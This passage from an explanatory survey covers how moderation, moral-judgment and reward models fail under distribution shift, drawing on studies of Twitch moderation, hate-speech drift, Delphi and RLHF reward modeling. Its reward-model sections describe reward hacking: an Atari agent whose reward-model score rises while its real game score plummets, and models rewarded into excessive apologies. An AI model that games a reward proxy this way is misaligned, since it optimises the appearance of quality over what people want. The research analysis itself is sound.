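Several kinds of shift could have contributed. The inputs differ (covariate shift), since 70% of the Twitch comments had fewer than four words and many contained slang, typing errors or pictures made of text. The rules also differ (concept shift). Many Twitch streamers forbid viewers from telling them how to play, mentioning other streamers or writing in another language, so the same comment may be acceptable on Reddit but not on Twitch.

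Moon and colleagues measured the effect of missing information separately. Three annotators tried to identify the rule behind each moderator's action. The annotators first saw only the user's last message, then up to two minutes of earlier chat, and finally the video as well. They could not identify a violation in 33% of cases with the message alone, 9% after seeing the chat, and 7% after also seeing the video. The number of comments they labelled as improper mentions of other streamers rose from 32 to 476 once they saw the chat. The annotators and the rule categories stayed the same, so the added information must have changed the labels.

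Including earlier messages also raised the Twitch model's F1 on Twitch from 0.70 to 0.91 but did not help the Reddit model. Context appears to help only a model that has learned how people on that site use context. The experiment does not isolate a difference in standards, because nobody judged the same comments under both sites' rules.

### New words and changed standards

Language and standards can also change on a single site. If forum members invent a new insult, the result is covariate shift, provided the moderators would always have removed comments with that meaning. Concept shift occurs if the moderators decide that an old insult is now harmless because the group it targeted has reclaimed it.

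When a word acquires an additional meaning, this can change either the inputs or the probability of a label given the same input. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, compiled 19 English words, including "snowflake" and "ratchet", that have derogatory senses alongside neutral ones. When the rest of a comment makes the sense clear, the insulting uses are new inputs. When it doesn't, as in "what a snowflake", the probability that these exact words are an insult has changed. The cause is then missing context, as with "I know where you live", and the moderators' standard may not have changed.

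*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models in two ways on hate speech that changes over time. One experiment isolates the effect of new vocabulary well, using 341 pairs of sentences in which the second sentence replaces a word with a recent coinage but keeps the meaning. Both sentences should therefore get the same label, but six models labeled them differently in more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4% and Perspective in 2.9%. A few models never did, but mostly because they gave every sentence the same label.

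In the other experiment, the models classified Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most were worse at detecting hateful posts from later years but better at recognising harmless ones. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Di Bonaventura and colleagues attribute the pattern to changes in meaning, topic and attitudes, but do not try to separate these causes.

Much of the fall may have a simpler cause. One model, FLAN-T5-small, had an F1 of zero on hateful posts in every year, which suggests that it labelled everything harmless. For such a model, recall on harmless posts is 1 and precision equals their share of the data, q, so its F1 on harmless posts is:

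F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

This score rose from 0.671 in 2017 to 0.828 in 2022, so q rose from about 50% to 71%, and hateful posts fell from about half of the test data to 29%. When hateful posts become rarer, a larger share of the posts a model flags as hateful are false positives. Its F1 on hateful posts therefore falls even if it classifies each kind of post as accurately as before.

GPT-4o's scores for 2017 imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 31% of harmless ones. If its error rates had stayed the same and only the class frequencies had changed to those of 2022, its F1 on hateful posts would have been 0.63, close to the actual 0.60. The change in class frequencies would thus account for about 13 of the 16 points it lost. For FLAN-T5-large, it would account for about 15 of 22 points. Changes in language may explain the rest, but the experiment is weak evidence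 of how much they lower performance.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also compared the models' rankings in these two experiments with their rankings on four fixed hate-speech benchmarks. The eight rank correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, and every 90% confidence interval included zero. The intervals are wide because there were only 20 models, so the negative values do not show that high benchmark scores predict poor performance on changing language. But a developer who chose a moderation model by its benchmark score would have little assurance that it could handle new words.

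Neither experiment shows people changing their standard for the same words. Finding such a change would require asking today's moderators to rejudge old comments and comparing their verdicts with the original ones. Drift monitors that track only incoming comments would miss it.

### Stated verdicts and real choices

Annotators usually judge cases in which their answers have no consequences. Psychologists have tested whether people choose differently when someone will really suffer. They usually do this with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one other person.

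In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested a version of the trolley problem with mice. In a laboratory, 192 students each saw a cage with five mice, a cage with one mouse and an electroshock machine connected to both. The experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

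In the laboratory, 84% of the students redirected the shock, while 66% of those who only imagined the situation said they would. Wavering would explain this gap only if it affected the imagined choices more than the real ones. The two groups also had different information, since a written description conveys little of what it is like to watch a timer count down beside live animals. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge situations they have never experienced, or may answer hypothetical questions partly to appear virtuous. Only in the second case would people have a different aim when answering the hypothetical question than when making the real choice.

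All the students had also rated ten hypothetical dilemmas. A preference for saving the greater number in these dilemmas predicted the imagined choice about the mice (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no relation), but its relation to the real choice was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.35). The paper concludes that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour. That conclusion is too strong for these figures, because the logarithms of the two odds ratios differ by less than one standard error. The students who imagined the choice also did so right after rating the dilemmas, while the others made theirs a week or two later, which gave their answers more time to vary. The average student in the laboratory also thought it slightly more likely than not that no shock would follow.

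The direction of the difference also varies. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) cite their own earlier experiments, which had stakes that included meals for orphans and produced the opposite result to the mouse experiment. Choices differed by culture too, as 80% of British participants chose to redirect the loss, compared with only 49% of Chinese participants.

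Later work used human volunteers. According to its abstract, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* had 794 participants choose between letting two people receive a painful electric shock and giving the shock to a third person instead. This time the shocks were real. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted their choices. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in an essay on the research, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

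Each participant faced the choice again after watching the first shock, and about a third switched. This is more than the roughly 20% expected from the kidney study, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Most of those who switched said they wanted to share the pain fairly, and one reported deliberately doing the opposite of the first time, so they do not seem to have been wavering. The number of people on each side was the same as before, but someone had already suffered. A label recorded after the first round would therefore be wrong for many participants in the second, even if their principles had not changed.

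On the forum, therefore, the same person may decide differently as an annotator than as a moderator, who can see that a member has already received two warnings this week. These experiments do not show which way the decisions would differ, because they concern a choice between two harms, while the moderator is deciding whether someone broke a rule.

### Judging people and judging machines

A developer may use judgments about human conduct to guide a machine, for instance by asking people what a nurse should do and training a care robot to do the same. This assumes that people want the same conduct from the robot as from the nurse.

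Moral judgments depend on who is acting, even when everyone involved is human. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, studied how the actor's role affects judgments of a trolley problem. When they moved the dilemma to a more familiar setting, the effect reversed. A developer therefore cannot measure such an effect in one setting and apply the same correction in others.

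*Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared how people judge a human and a robot facing the same choice in a trolley-style story about a mine. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice one person to save several, and blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so. They blamed the human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) found that American and Japanese participants judged robots similarly. If these answers reflect what people want from real robots, a robot trained on judgments of the human's choices would learn to hold back in cases where people expect it to act.

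People may judge humans and machines differently even when they hold them to the same standard. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz asked whether a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system should launch a military strike that would hit a terrorist compound but might kill a child. Among participants willing to judge machines morally, large majorities said that each should launch the strike, so they applied the same norm to all three. Yet they distributed blame differently between the human and the machines. The researchers propose that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, which can justify a decision, and are less ready to see a machine that way. On that account, participants assumed different facts about the agents. In this scenario, labels collected for the pilot would have suited the machines on whether to launch the strike, but not on how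 much blame each agent deserved.

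## How models trained on moral judgments handle unfamiliar cases

Even when the right people have answered the right question, their labels cover only some of the cases a model will have to judge. The forum's members will write comments unlike any in the training set, and the developer needs to know whether the model will judge those comments as the moderators would. Researchers have studied this problem with models of everyday morality, whose users can type in almost anything.

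### Delphi

The best-known of these models is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. A user enters a situation, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi returns a short verdict, such as "It's bad". Delphi is now mainly of historical interest because it builds on a language model from 2020. The team did not publish its final account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, until 2025.

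The researchers trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgments compiled from existing datasets. Most came from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. People made fewer separate judgments than this total, because the researchers rewrote many items into several forms. For example, they turned rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" and reversed versions of them into 478,000 statements to agree or disagree with.

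The team reports that Delphi agreed with people 92.8% of the time on held-out items. This figure equals the average of two scores in the 2021 paper, 91.2% for free-form verdicts and 94.3% for yes-or-no questions. For both scores, three crowdworkers judged whether each of Delphi's answers was plausible, and the majority decided. This test is lenient because two opposite answers to a contested question may both be plausible. Delphi's accuracy was 80.4% when it had to match each situation's labeled class (positive, negative or up to the individual), and 93.5% when the researchers counted "positive" and "up to the individual" as one class.

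The held-out items came from the same datasets and templates as the training items, so they were new to Delphi but similar to what it had seen. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy when trained on only 0.1% of the examples, compared with 93.2% when trained on all of them.

A harder test used 259 situations that the researchers wrote by adding context to simple actions. Delphi labeled "killing a bear" wrong, doing so to save a child okay, and doing so to please a child wrong. It was right on 88.7% of the situations. GPT-3, a general-purpose language model of the time, was right on 75.4% when given three examples and 72.6% when given 30. When added context made people more or less approving, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, but the size of the change also matched in only 74.5% of cases.

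The difference between 92.8% and 88.7% is weak evidence of how much unfamiliarity reduces performance. The second figure is based on 259 items, so it is uncertain by about four percentage points either way, and the two sets of items also differ in ways other than novelty.

To test for bias, the researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall, but 6.1% of those about socio-economic groups such as poor or homeless people. When the statements said that people "should have" a right, the overall rejection rate fell to 0.2%. The original wording is ambiguous because it can also mean that poor people enjoy this right in practice. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from Delphi judging whether the statements were factually true, when the researchers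 meant to ask a moral question.

Delphi handled the norms of other cultures unevenly. It labeled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but also labeled it acceptable in Qatar, which the researchers count as a mistake. It labeled eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean. The inputs named the country, but the training labels came mostly from Americans and gave Delphi little chance to learn how norms differ between countries.

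### Predicting opinions and judging cases

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues argue that no level of accuracy would make a model like Delphi safe to rely on for moral decisions. An earlier version of their critique appeared as *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021).

One of their objections is that a few words of text leave out most of what a person on the scene would know, and it may be impossible to determine in advance which of the missing facts matter. No one knows what a representative sample of moral situations would look like, so any test score is hard to interpret. Some labels are also not about morality. For example, Delphi called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is sound health advice but not moral criticism.

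Another objection is that a model trained on people's opinions can at best reproduce what those people thought at the time. Talat and colleagues contrast moral questions with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Anyone could check the ox's weight, but they argue that moral questions have no such answer, and that past majorities have accepted practices as bad as slavery. They think moral views develop through debate, which a model that gives verdicts tends to shut off. They also reject the claim that Delphi only describes opinions, because calling an action wrong is prescriptive.

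Jiang and colleagues reply that one can report moral opinions without endorsing them, as the World Values Survey has done since 1981, and they oppose using Delphi to make real decisions. Their defense of averaging judgments takes no position on whether moral truths exist. If such truths exist, people can hope that averaging many judgments gets closer to them, as averaging many guesses does for the number of marbles in a jar. People who don't believe in moral truths can still use the judgments as a starting point for a shared morality. Jiang and colleagues also deny that conflicting labels are a fatal flaw, since moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and revise them together with general principles until the two fit. They concede that Delphi does not carry out this revision itself.

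The comparison with a survey describes what the researchers intended better than it describes Delphi's answers. A survey reports what share of a particular population holds a view, but Delphi outputs "It's wrong" without specifying whose view that is. An answer such as "most American crowdworkers would call this wrong" would address much of the objection.

The dispute is largely about what the model is supposed to learn. The labels are the right kind of data if the model is meant to predict what these annotators would say about a new situation, and the question is then how well it generalises. But if the model is meant to judge what one ought to do, the labels are a proxy, and testing on more labels of the same kind cannot measure the gap between the annotators' judgments and the correct ones. The objection about missing context applies in both cases.

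### Changing a case slightly

A model can score well by associating words with verdicts, because "helping" appears mostly in descriptions of good actions and "killing" in descriptions of bad ones. A contrast set is designed to expose this shortcut. The tester takes a labelled case, changes it just enough that the right verdict flips, and checks whether the model's verdict flips too. In a separate test, the tester changes a detail that should make no difference and checks that the model's verdict stays the same.

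*Moral Stories*, one of Delphi's source datasets, is well suited to contrast sets because each story gives a moral and an immoral action for the same norm, situation and intention. In one story, Mike has failed a big test and wants to release his frustration physically, so he goes to a boxing gym and hits heavy bags. An immoral alternative might be to hit a classmate. A model that used only Mike's situation and intention would judge both actions the same way and be wrong about one of them.

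Some tasks in ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments, use groups of four or five examples that differ only slightly, and a model gets credit only if it classifies the whole group correctly. Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on 100 further examples per task and tested it on these groups. The benchmark also has a harder test set:

| Task | Examples per group | Groups entirely right, regular test | Groups entirely right, hard test |
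|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 4 | 55.6% | 43.3% |
| Duties (deontology) | 4 | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Virtues | 5 | 29.5% | 18.2% |

These scores are less bad than they look. If its mistakes are independent, a model needs about 86% accuracy on single examples to get 55.6% of the groups of four entirely right, since 0.86⁴ is about 0.55. But a model with that accuracy still makes at least one mistake in almost half of these groups, so an ordinary accuracy figure can hide how often it misses the detail that should change the verdict. Delphi also scored lower because it had little training on each task.

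Delphi also sometimes changed its judgment when a change in wording should have made no difference. It accepted practising the drums at 12:00 and 12:15 but called it rude at 12:30. It called torturing a cat in secret "cruel" but said doing so "if others don't see it" was "okay". A pleasant-sounding addition could also make it accept a terrible act, such as genocide "if it creates jobs". These failures were hand-picked, so they do not show how common such errors were.

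Jiang and colleagues later built a hybrid version of Delphi that also applied ten general moral rules, such as "do not kill", and searched for the verdict that best fit both the rules and Delphi's predictions. They report that this raised accuracy by 3.7% on morally charged queries that had been difficult for Delphi and lowered it by 2.0% on ordinary items.

### Adding irrelevant details

More recent work has tested general-purpose language models, which are trained on far more than moral labels. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories before moral questions. The stories, chosen to be irrelevant to the questions, described something pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The idea came from psychology, where some experiments suggest that people are more helpful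 when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower.

The team tested GPT-4.1 and three small models with three or four billion parameters each. When a model had to choose between two actions that both broke a moral rule, adding a story changed the probability it gave to an action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of story. These averages measure the size of the change, regardless of direction. They don't show how often a model's choice changed, because a model that goes from 95% to 85% still chooses the same action.

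Other questions had an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. On these, adding an unpleasant story lowered the probability of the right action by an average of 30 points in the worst-affected model, Llama 3.2 3B. Compared with neutral stories, however, unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most 9 points. At least two-thirds of Llama's drop therefore came from adding any story, not from the story's unpleasantness.

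Emotional content mattered more when the models judged other people's behaviour. On 500 situations from Delphi's training collection, unpleasant stories raised the probability Gemma 3 4B assigned to the verdict "wrong" by 48 points compared with no story and 53 points compared with neutral stories. On 250 longer dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the stories changed the models' verdicts, but in no consistent direction.

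Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help, and in two models it made the effect larger. Letting Qwen3 4B reason before answering made little difference. In one case, its written reasoning treated a story about an untidy roommate as a clue to the user's mood and therefore to what the user would do. This suggests that the problem arises partly because language models first learn by predicting text, and a story about a bad morning is relevant to predicting what someone will do, even though it is irrelevant to what they ought to do.

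Shaw and colleagues found smaller effects in GPT-4.1 than in the small models. Larger models tended to be slightly less sensitive, with exceptions. The largest effects are therefore poor evidence about today's leading systems. People asked the same controversial moral question twice contradict themselves about a fifth of the time, so perfect stability is too high a standard for models.

### Moral language on another site

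The tests so far change individual cases, but a whole collection of texts can also be unfamiliar, as when a developer trains a classifier on one website and uses it on another. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) measured how much this kind of change worsens the performance of classifiers that detect moral content. These classifiers identify which of five moral concerns a text expresses, not whether an action is right. "Stand with our troops", for example, counts as an appeal to loyalty.

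The researchers used about 35,000 tweets and 18,000 Reddit comments, all labelled by people, and trained the same language model, DeBERTa, on each set. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is guesswork):

| Moral concern | Tweets, trained on tweets | Tweets, trained on Reddit | Reddit, trained on Reddit | Reddit, trained on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.899 | 0.749 | 0.869 | 0.775 |
| Care | 0.897 | 0.811 | 0.896 | 0.823 |
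| Fairness | 0.906 | 0.770 | 0.830 | 0.745 |
| Loyalty | 0.866 | 0.713 | 0.878 | 0.777 |
| Sanctity | 0.875 | 0.761 | 0.859 | 0.804 |

Training on Reddit comments instead of tweets lowered the AUC on tweets by an average of 0.13, and training on tweets instead of Reddit comments lowered the AUC on Reddit comments by an average of 0.08. Label shift alone cannot explain this. If the sites differed only in how common loyal comments were, a model would rank a random loyal comment above a random other one just as often on either site, so the AUC would not change.

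That leaves covariate and concept shift, which the experiment cannot separate. The tweets were about subjects such as Hurricane Sandy and the Baltimore protests, while the Reddit comments covered American and French politics and everyday life. The two projects also used different annotators and different categories, and Skórski and Landowska had to merge the categories into a common set. They counted a concern as present if at least one annotator had marked it, so the labels depend on how many annotators read each text.

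The paper's main conclusion is that specially trained classifiers detect moral concerns much better than general-purpose language models. But most of that advantage depends on training and testing on the same dataset. Averaged over the five concerns, DeBERTa's F1 on tweets was 0.74 after training on tweets and 0.60 after training on Reddit, compared with 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 4 with a simple prompt and no training on either dataset. On Reddit, the corresponding figures were 0.58, 0.49 and 0.46. About 70% of DeBERTa's lead therefore disappeared when it was tested on an unfamiliar dataset. It had presumably learned, in part, how a particular project's annotators used the categories. Even the remaining lead is uncertain, because DeBERTa's reported recall does not match its false-negative rate. The two figures probably come from different cut-off scores, and a cut-off chosen to maximise F1 would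 overstate DeBERTa's performance.

### Finding what matters in a cluttered story

Most tests of moral judgment present a case with most of the irrelevant details already removed. A dilemma about a lie mentions the lie, the reason for it and the person it might hurt, and little else. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 evaluations of language models from 2020 to 2025 and found that almost all of them highlighted the morally relevant features. Only one required models to pick out those features from a raw stream of information. Three-quarters scored the models' verdicts against a reference answer, and only three tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information.

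In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compared how six models handled tidy and cluttered cases. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. All six are now old, so the results point to a possible weakness but don't measure current systems.

In the first experiment, models and ordinary people responded to 12 short cases from published research. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared pairs of responses and chose the better one on each of these five tasks. They were not told to look for agreement with any reference verdict.

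From these choices, the researchers estimated a score β for each model, with the human responses fixed at zero. They used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a model's response beats the human one is:

P(model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

A score of zero means a 50% chance of winning. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, which corresponds to a 58% chance. Across the five tasks, no model did significantly worse than people, and each did significantly better on at least one.

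The second experiment used 12 new scenarios. The researchers started from unpublished stories, had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language, and asked an expert in moral philosophy to select the final cases. Important facts now sat among irrelevant details. Professional philosophers also wrote responses, and 586 people judged the pairs. The table converts the scores for identifying relevant features into chances of beating the ordinary person's response:

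| Model | Published cases | New, cluttered cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |

Claude and Gemini also did significantly worse than people at weighting the features. No model differed significantly from people in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a clear conclusion, and Gemini did better at recognising what further information was needed. The models were therefore mostly weak at noticing what was relevant. A moderation model with this weakness would miss the one threatening sentence in a long complaint about parking, even if it judges threats well when someone points them out.

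The reversal is real but modest, since Claude's response still beat the human one about 40% of the time. The judges also often disagreed. On average, 72% to 73% of them chose the more popular response in a pair, while random choices would produce majorities of a little over 60% in groups of this size.

The experiments also differed in several other ways. The published cases may have been in the models' training data, but the new ones were not, so the models may have lost the benefits of both familiarity and tidy presentation. Different people wrote the human responses, and the researchers selected the best response to each case, so stronger human answers in the second experiment could have lowered every model's score. Most judges lived in North America in the first experiment and in Britain in the second. People may also have reacted to the models' style. A cleaner test would give everyone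 the same new cases in both a tidy and a cluttered version.

The philosophers did no better than ordinary people on any task. Either philosophical expertise adds little in everyday cases, or judges without training in it do not recognise what it adds. If the second explanation is right, the judges' choices are themselves a proxy label for moral skill.

### Training on a theory

A model can learn to reason from principles instead of learning from people's verdicts, and this might carry over better to unfamiliar cases. *MoralReason* (2025) trained language models to reason under a named ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on overall welfare. After training, the models' decisions in scenarios absent from their training agreed with the chosen theory more often than before. This is evidence that training can teach a way of reasoning that applies beyond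 the training cases.

This is not evidence that the models agreed more with people, because a theory supplies its own target judgment and few people follow one theory consistently. A model that follows its training target more closely may even agree less with the forum's moderators, as in the example of the 150 disputed comments.

The advantage of using a moral theory rather than moderators' verdicts is that a developer can say in advance what the right answer to a new case is, at least if the facts are clear, without anyone having to ask the moderators.

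### Moral performance and moral competence

In *Nature*, Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving those answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Delphi's score on held-out items measures performance. Contrast sets and distractors come closer to measuring competence, because they show what a verdict depends on.

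Whether a model has learned the right reason for a verdict matters most outside the labelled cases. Suppose that in the forum's training data, nearly every comment that insults a member also contains a swear word. One model learns to look for insults, another learns to look for swear words, and both score 97% on the test set. The second model will miss a polite but vicious insult and remove a comment that swears happily about a football result, while the first will judge both correctly. The test set did not reveal this difference because the two methods gave the same verdict on almost every comment in it.

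A competent model should therefore be more predictable in new cases, but competence is hard to measure. A model may have learned to write convincing reasons that played no part in its verdict, so asking for its reasons is not enough. Kilov and colleagues had people judge written responses, so their results do not show what produced the models' conclusions. Snoswell and colleagues add that understanding moral concepts does not guarantee acting on them. A model might explain correctly why threats are wrong and still fail to remove one as a moderator. Changing details of a case and checking how the verdict changes gives better evidence, but only about the variations that someone thought to try.

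A developer also could not predict from a model's competence which side it will take when reasonable people disagree. The annotators who count sarcasm as disrespect may be attentive, consistent and able to give good reasons for their view. A model that learned to judge as they do could recognise sarcasm in slang it had never seen, and would then remove sarcastic comments that the moderators would keep.

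## Preference labels and reward models in new settings

Suppose the forum's developer also wants a language model to write messages explaining to members why the moderators removed their comments. There is no single correct message, but annotators can read two messages and say which is better. Their answer is a preference label. Chatbot developers use many such labels to train a reward model, which scores another model's outputs.

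### From comparisons to a reward model

A reward model receives a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. Its training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which Kilov and colleagues used to score responses to moral cases. Here the gap between two answers' scores takes the place of β:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives a score of 2.0 to a message that explains the rule and 0.5 to one that only announces the removal. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the explanation is 82%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the annotator's actual choice, about 0.2 if the annotator prefers the explanation and 1.7 if not. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average penalty. If 82% of annotators prefer the explanation, a gap of 1.5 minimizes it.

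Only the gap between two messages' reward scores matters. A gap of zero can mean that everyone finds the messages equally good or that half the annotators strongly prefer each one. Since the gap is the same in both cases, it's easy to overlook the question of whose preferences should count.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the scores then steer a language model. The developer first trains the language model to imitate example answers, samples pairs of answers from it, and has annotators compare them. After training a reward model on the comparisons, the developer uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model is trained to maximise:

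average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the model's probabilities, and λ sets the penalty for moving them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the ideal solution to this problem to trace how a systematic shift in annotators' preferences reaches the language model. In that solution, training multiplies the odds of answer A against answer B by e^((r_A − r_B)/λ). If a bias shared by the annotators adds 0.5 to A's score, it multiplies A's odds by 2.7 when λ is 0.5, and by 148 when λ is 0.1. A small bias in the labels can therefore change the model's behaviour a great deal when the penalty is weak.

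Even unbiased labels may not match deployment. Users, topics and standards may differ from those the annotators dealt with, and reinforcement learning can create a mismatch even if these stay the same.

### Answers that no annotator compared

The annotators compared answers from the starting model, but the reward model scores answers from a model that keeps changing during training. This is a covariate shift, since the answers change while the annotators' standard stays the same. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers with apologies. One apology may well improve a message about a removed comment, but a language model rewarded for apologies may start to write messages that contain little else, and no annotator has compared messages like that.

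Ackermann and colleagues show that even with unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers, the procedure may not reach the best language model. A reward model that cannot reproduce human judgments exactly will fit them best on the answers the starting model tends to give, but a different fit would be better for the model's later answers.

An early experiment in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) used Atari games, where the true score is known. The researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score plummeted.

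For language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaced human annotators with a large "gold" reward model and trained other reward models on its labels. As the language model moved away from its starting point, its gold score first rose and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the possible improvement in a simplified setting:

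gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, the gain with 10,000 comparisons is at most 3.3σ, and permitting a KL divergence above 5.3 does not raise that limit. With a million comparisons, the limit is only 4.5σ. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold scores. The gold standard was again a model, so the experiments do not measure any gap between the labels and what people want.

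Optimization does not always make a reward model unreliable. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the gap between reward and truth stayed flat throughout training, and the average reward never exceeded the share of correct answers. However, the language model was small, and the researchers could check the reward against an answer key, which does not exist for messages to forum members.

### New prompts and new answers

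Developers often reuse reward models that others have trained. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training a language model, takes all the rewards for one training stage from an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The team found that the broad, complex prompts in the HelpSteer3 dataset were difficult for this reward model to score consistently.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured the effect of unfamiliar text more directly. They took a reward model trained on English, had software translate texts and their summaries into French, Spanish and German, and kept the original preference labels:

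| Text to summarise | Summaries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so translating the summaries removed about 30% of the reward model's advantage over chance. This is close to a pure covariate shift, because the better summary should normally remain better in French, though translation errors may have changed which summary was better in a few cases.

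*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys this and similar results but mistakenly attributes the 65.7% to random word changes. It also describes a reward model for mathematical reasoning that transferred well to physics and chemistry but much less well to psychology and history.

How a model learns from comparisons also matters. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and the change in an answer's probability then serves as an implicit score. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that separate reward models were more accurate than these implicit scores in 52% of experiments on familiar data, but in over 90% on data from other sources.

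### When the user states a preference

Two users can ask the same question and want different answers. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adjust to these differences. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in style, such as how formal, technical or detailed they were. A language model then wrote a prompt to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suitable for a safety workshop with teenagers. Each prompt also had two paraphrases.

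Qwen3-235B, a general language model prompted to rank the answers, performed best of the 24 reward models. It chose the intended answer from the four in 49.27% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the reward model behind Rufus-Air, reached 49.16%. Skywork was right in 69.97% of comparisons between two answers, but to choose the intended answer from four, it must rank that answer above all three others.

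The two leading models differed much more in consistency. Skywork's model ranked all four answers in the same order across all three phrasings of a prompt 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B.

These results concern style in English. A language model wrote each prompt to fit one intended answer, and no user chose that answer. Automated reviewers checked the items and people inspected a fifth of them, but some prompts may still suit two answers almost equally well. Zhou and Li did not test whether a higher-scoring reward model produces a better language model.

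### Labels from a weaker model

People may be unable to judge the answers of very capable models. Researchers study this problem by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, hoping the strong model will surpass it. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked whether the strong model's gains over the weaker one carry over to other preference datasets.

They trained a small reward model on half of a dataset with its original labels. The small model labelled the other half, and a larger model learned from those labels. The researchers then tested the larger model on the same dataset and on others that also concerned helpfulness. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters and a teacher with one billion, the accuracies were:

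| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 68.9% | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 70.3% | 62.7% | 76.7% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 was barely better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful, but its teacher did even worse, at 53.0%. Across two model families and datasets on both helpfulness and harmlessness, the strong model trained on weak labels without any special technique beat its teacher in 22 of 24 tests on an unfamiliar dataset, although accuracy was often poor.

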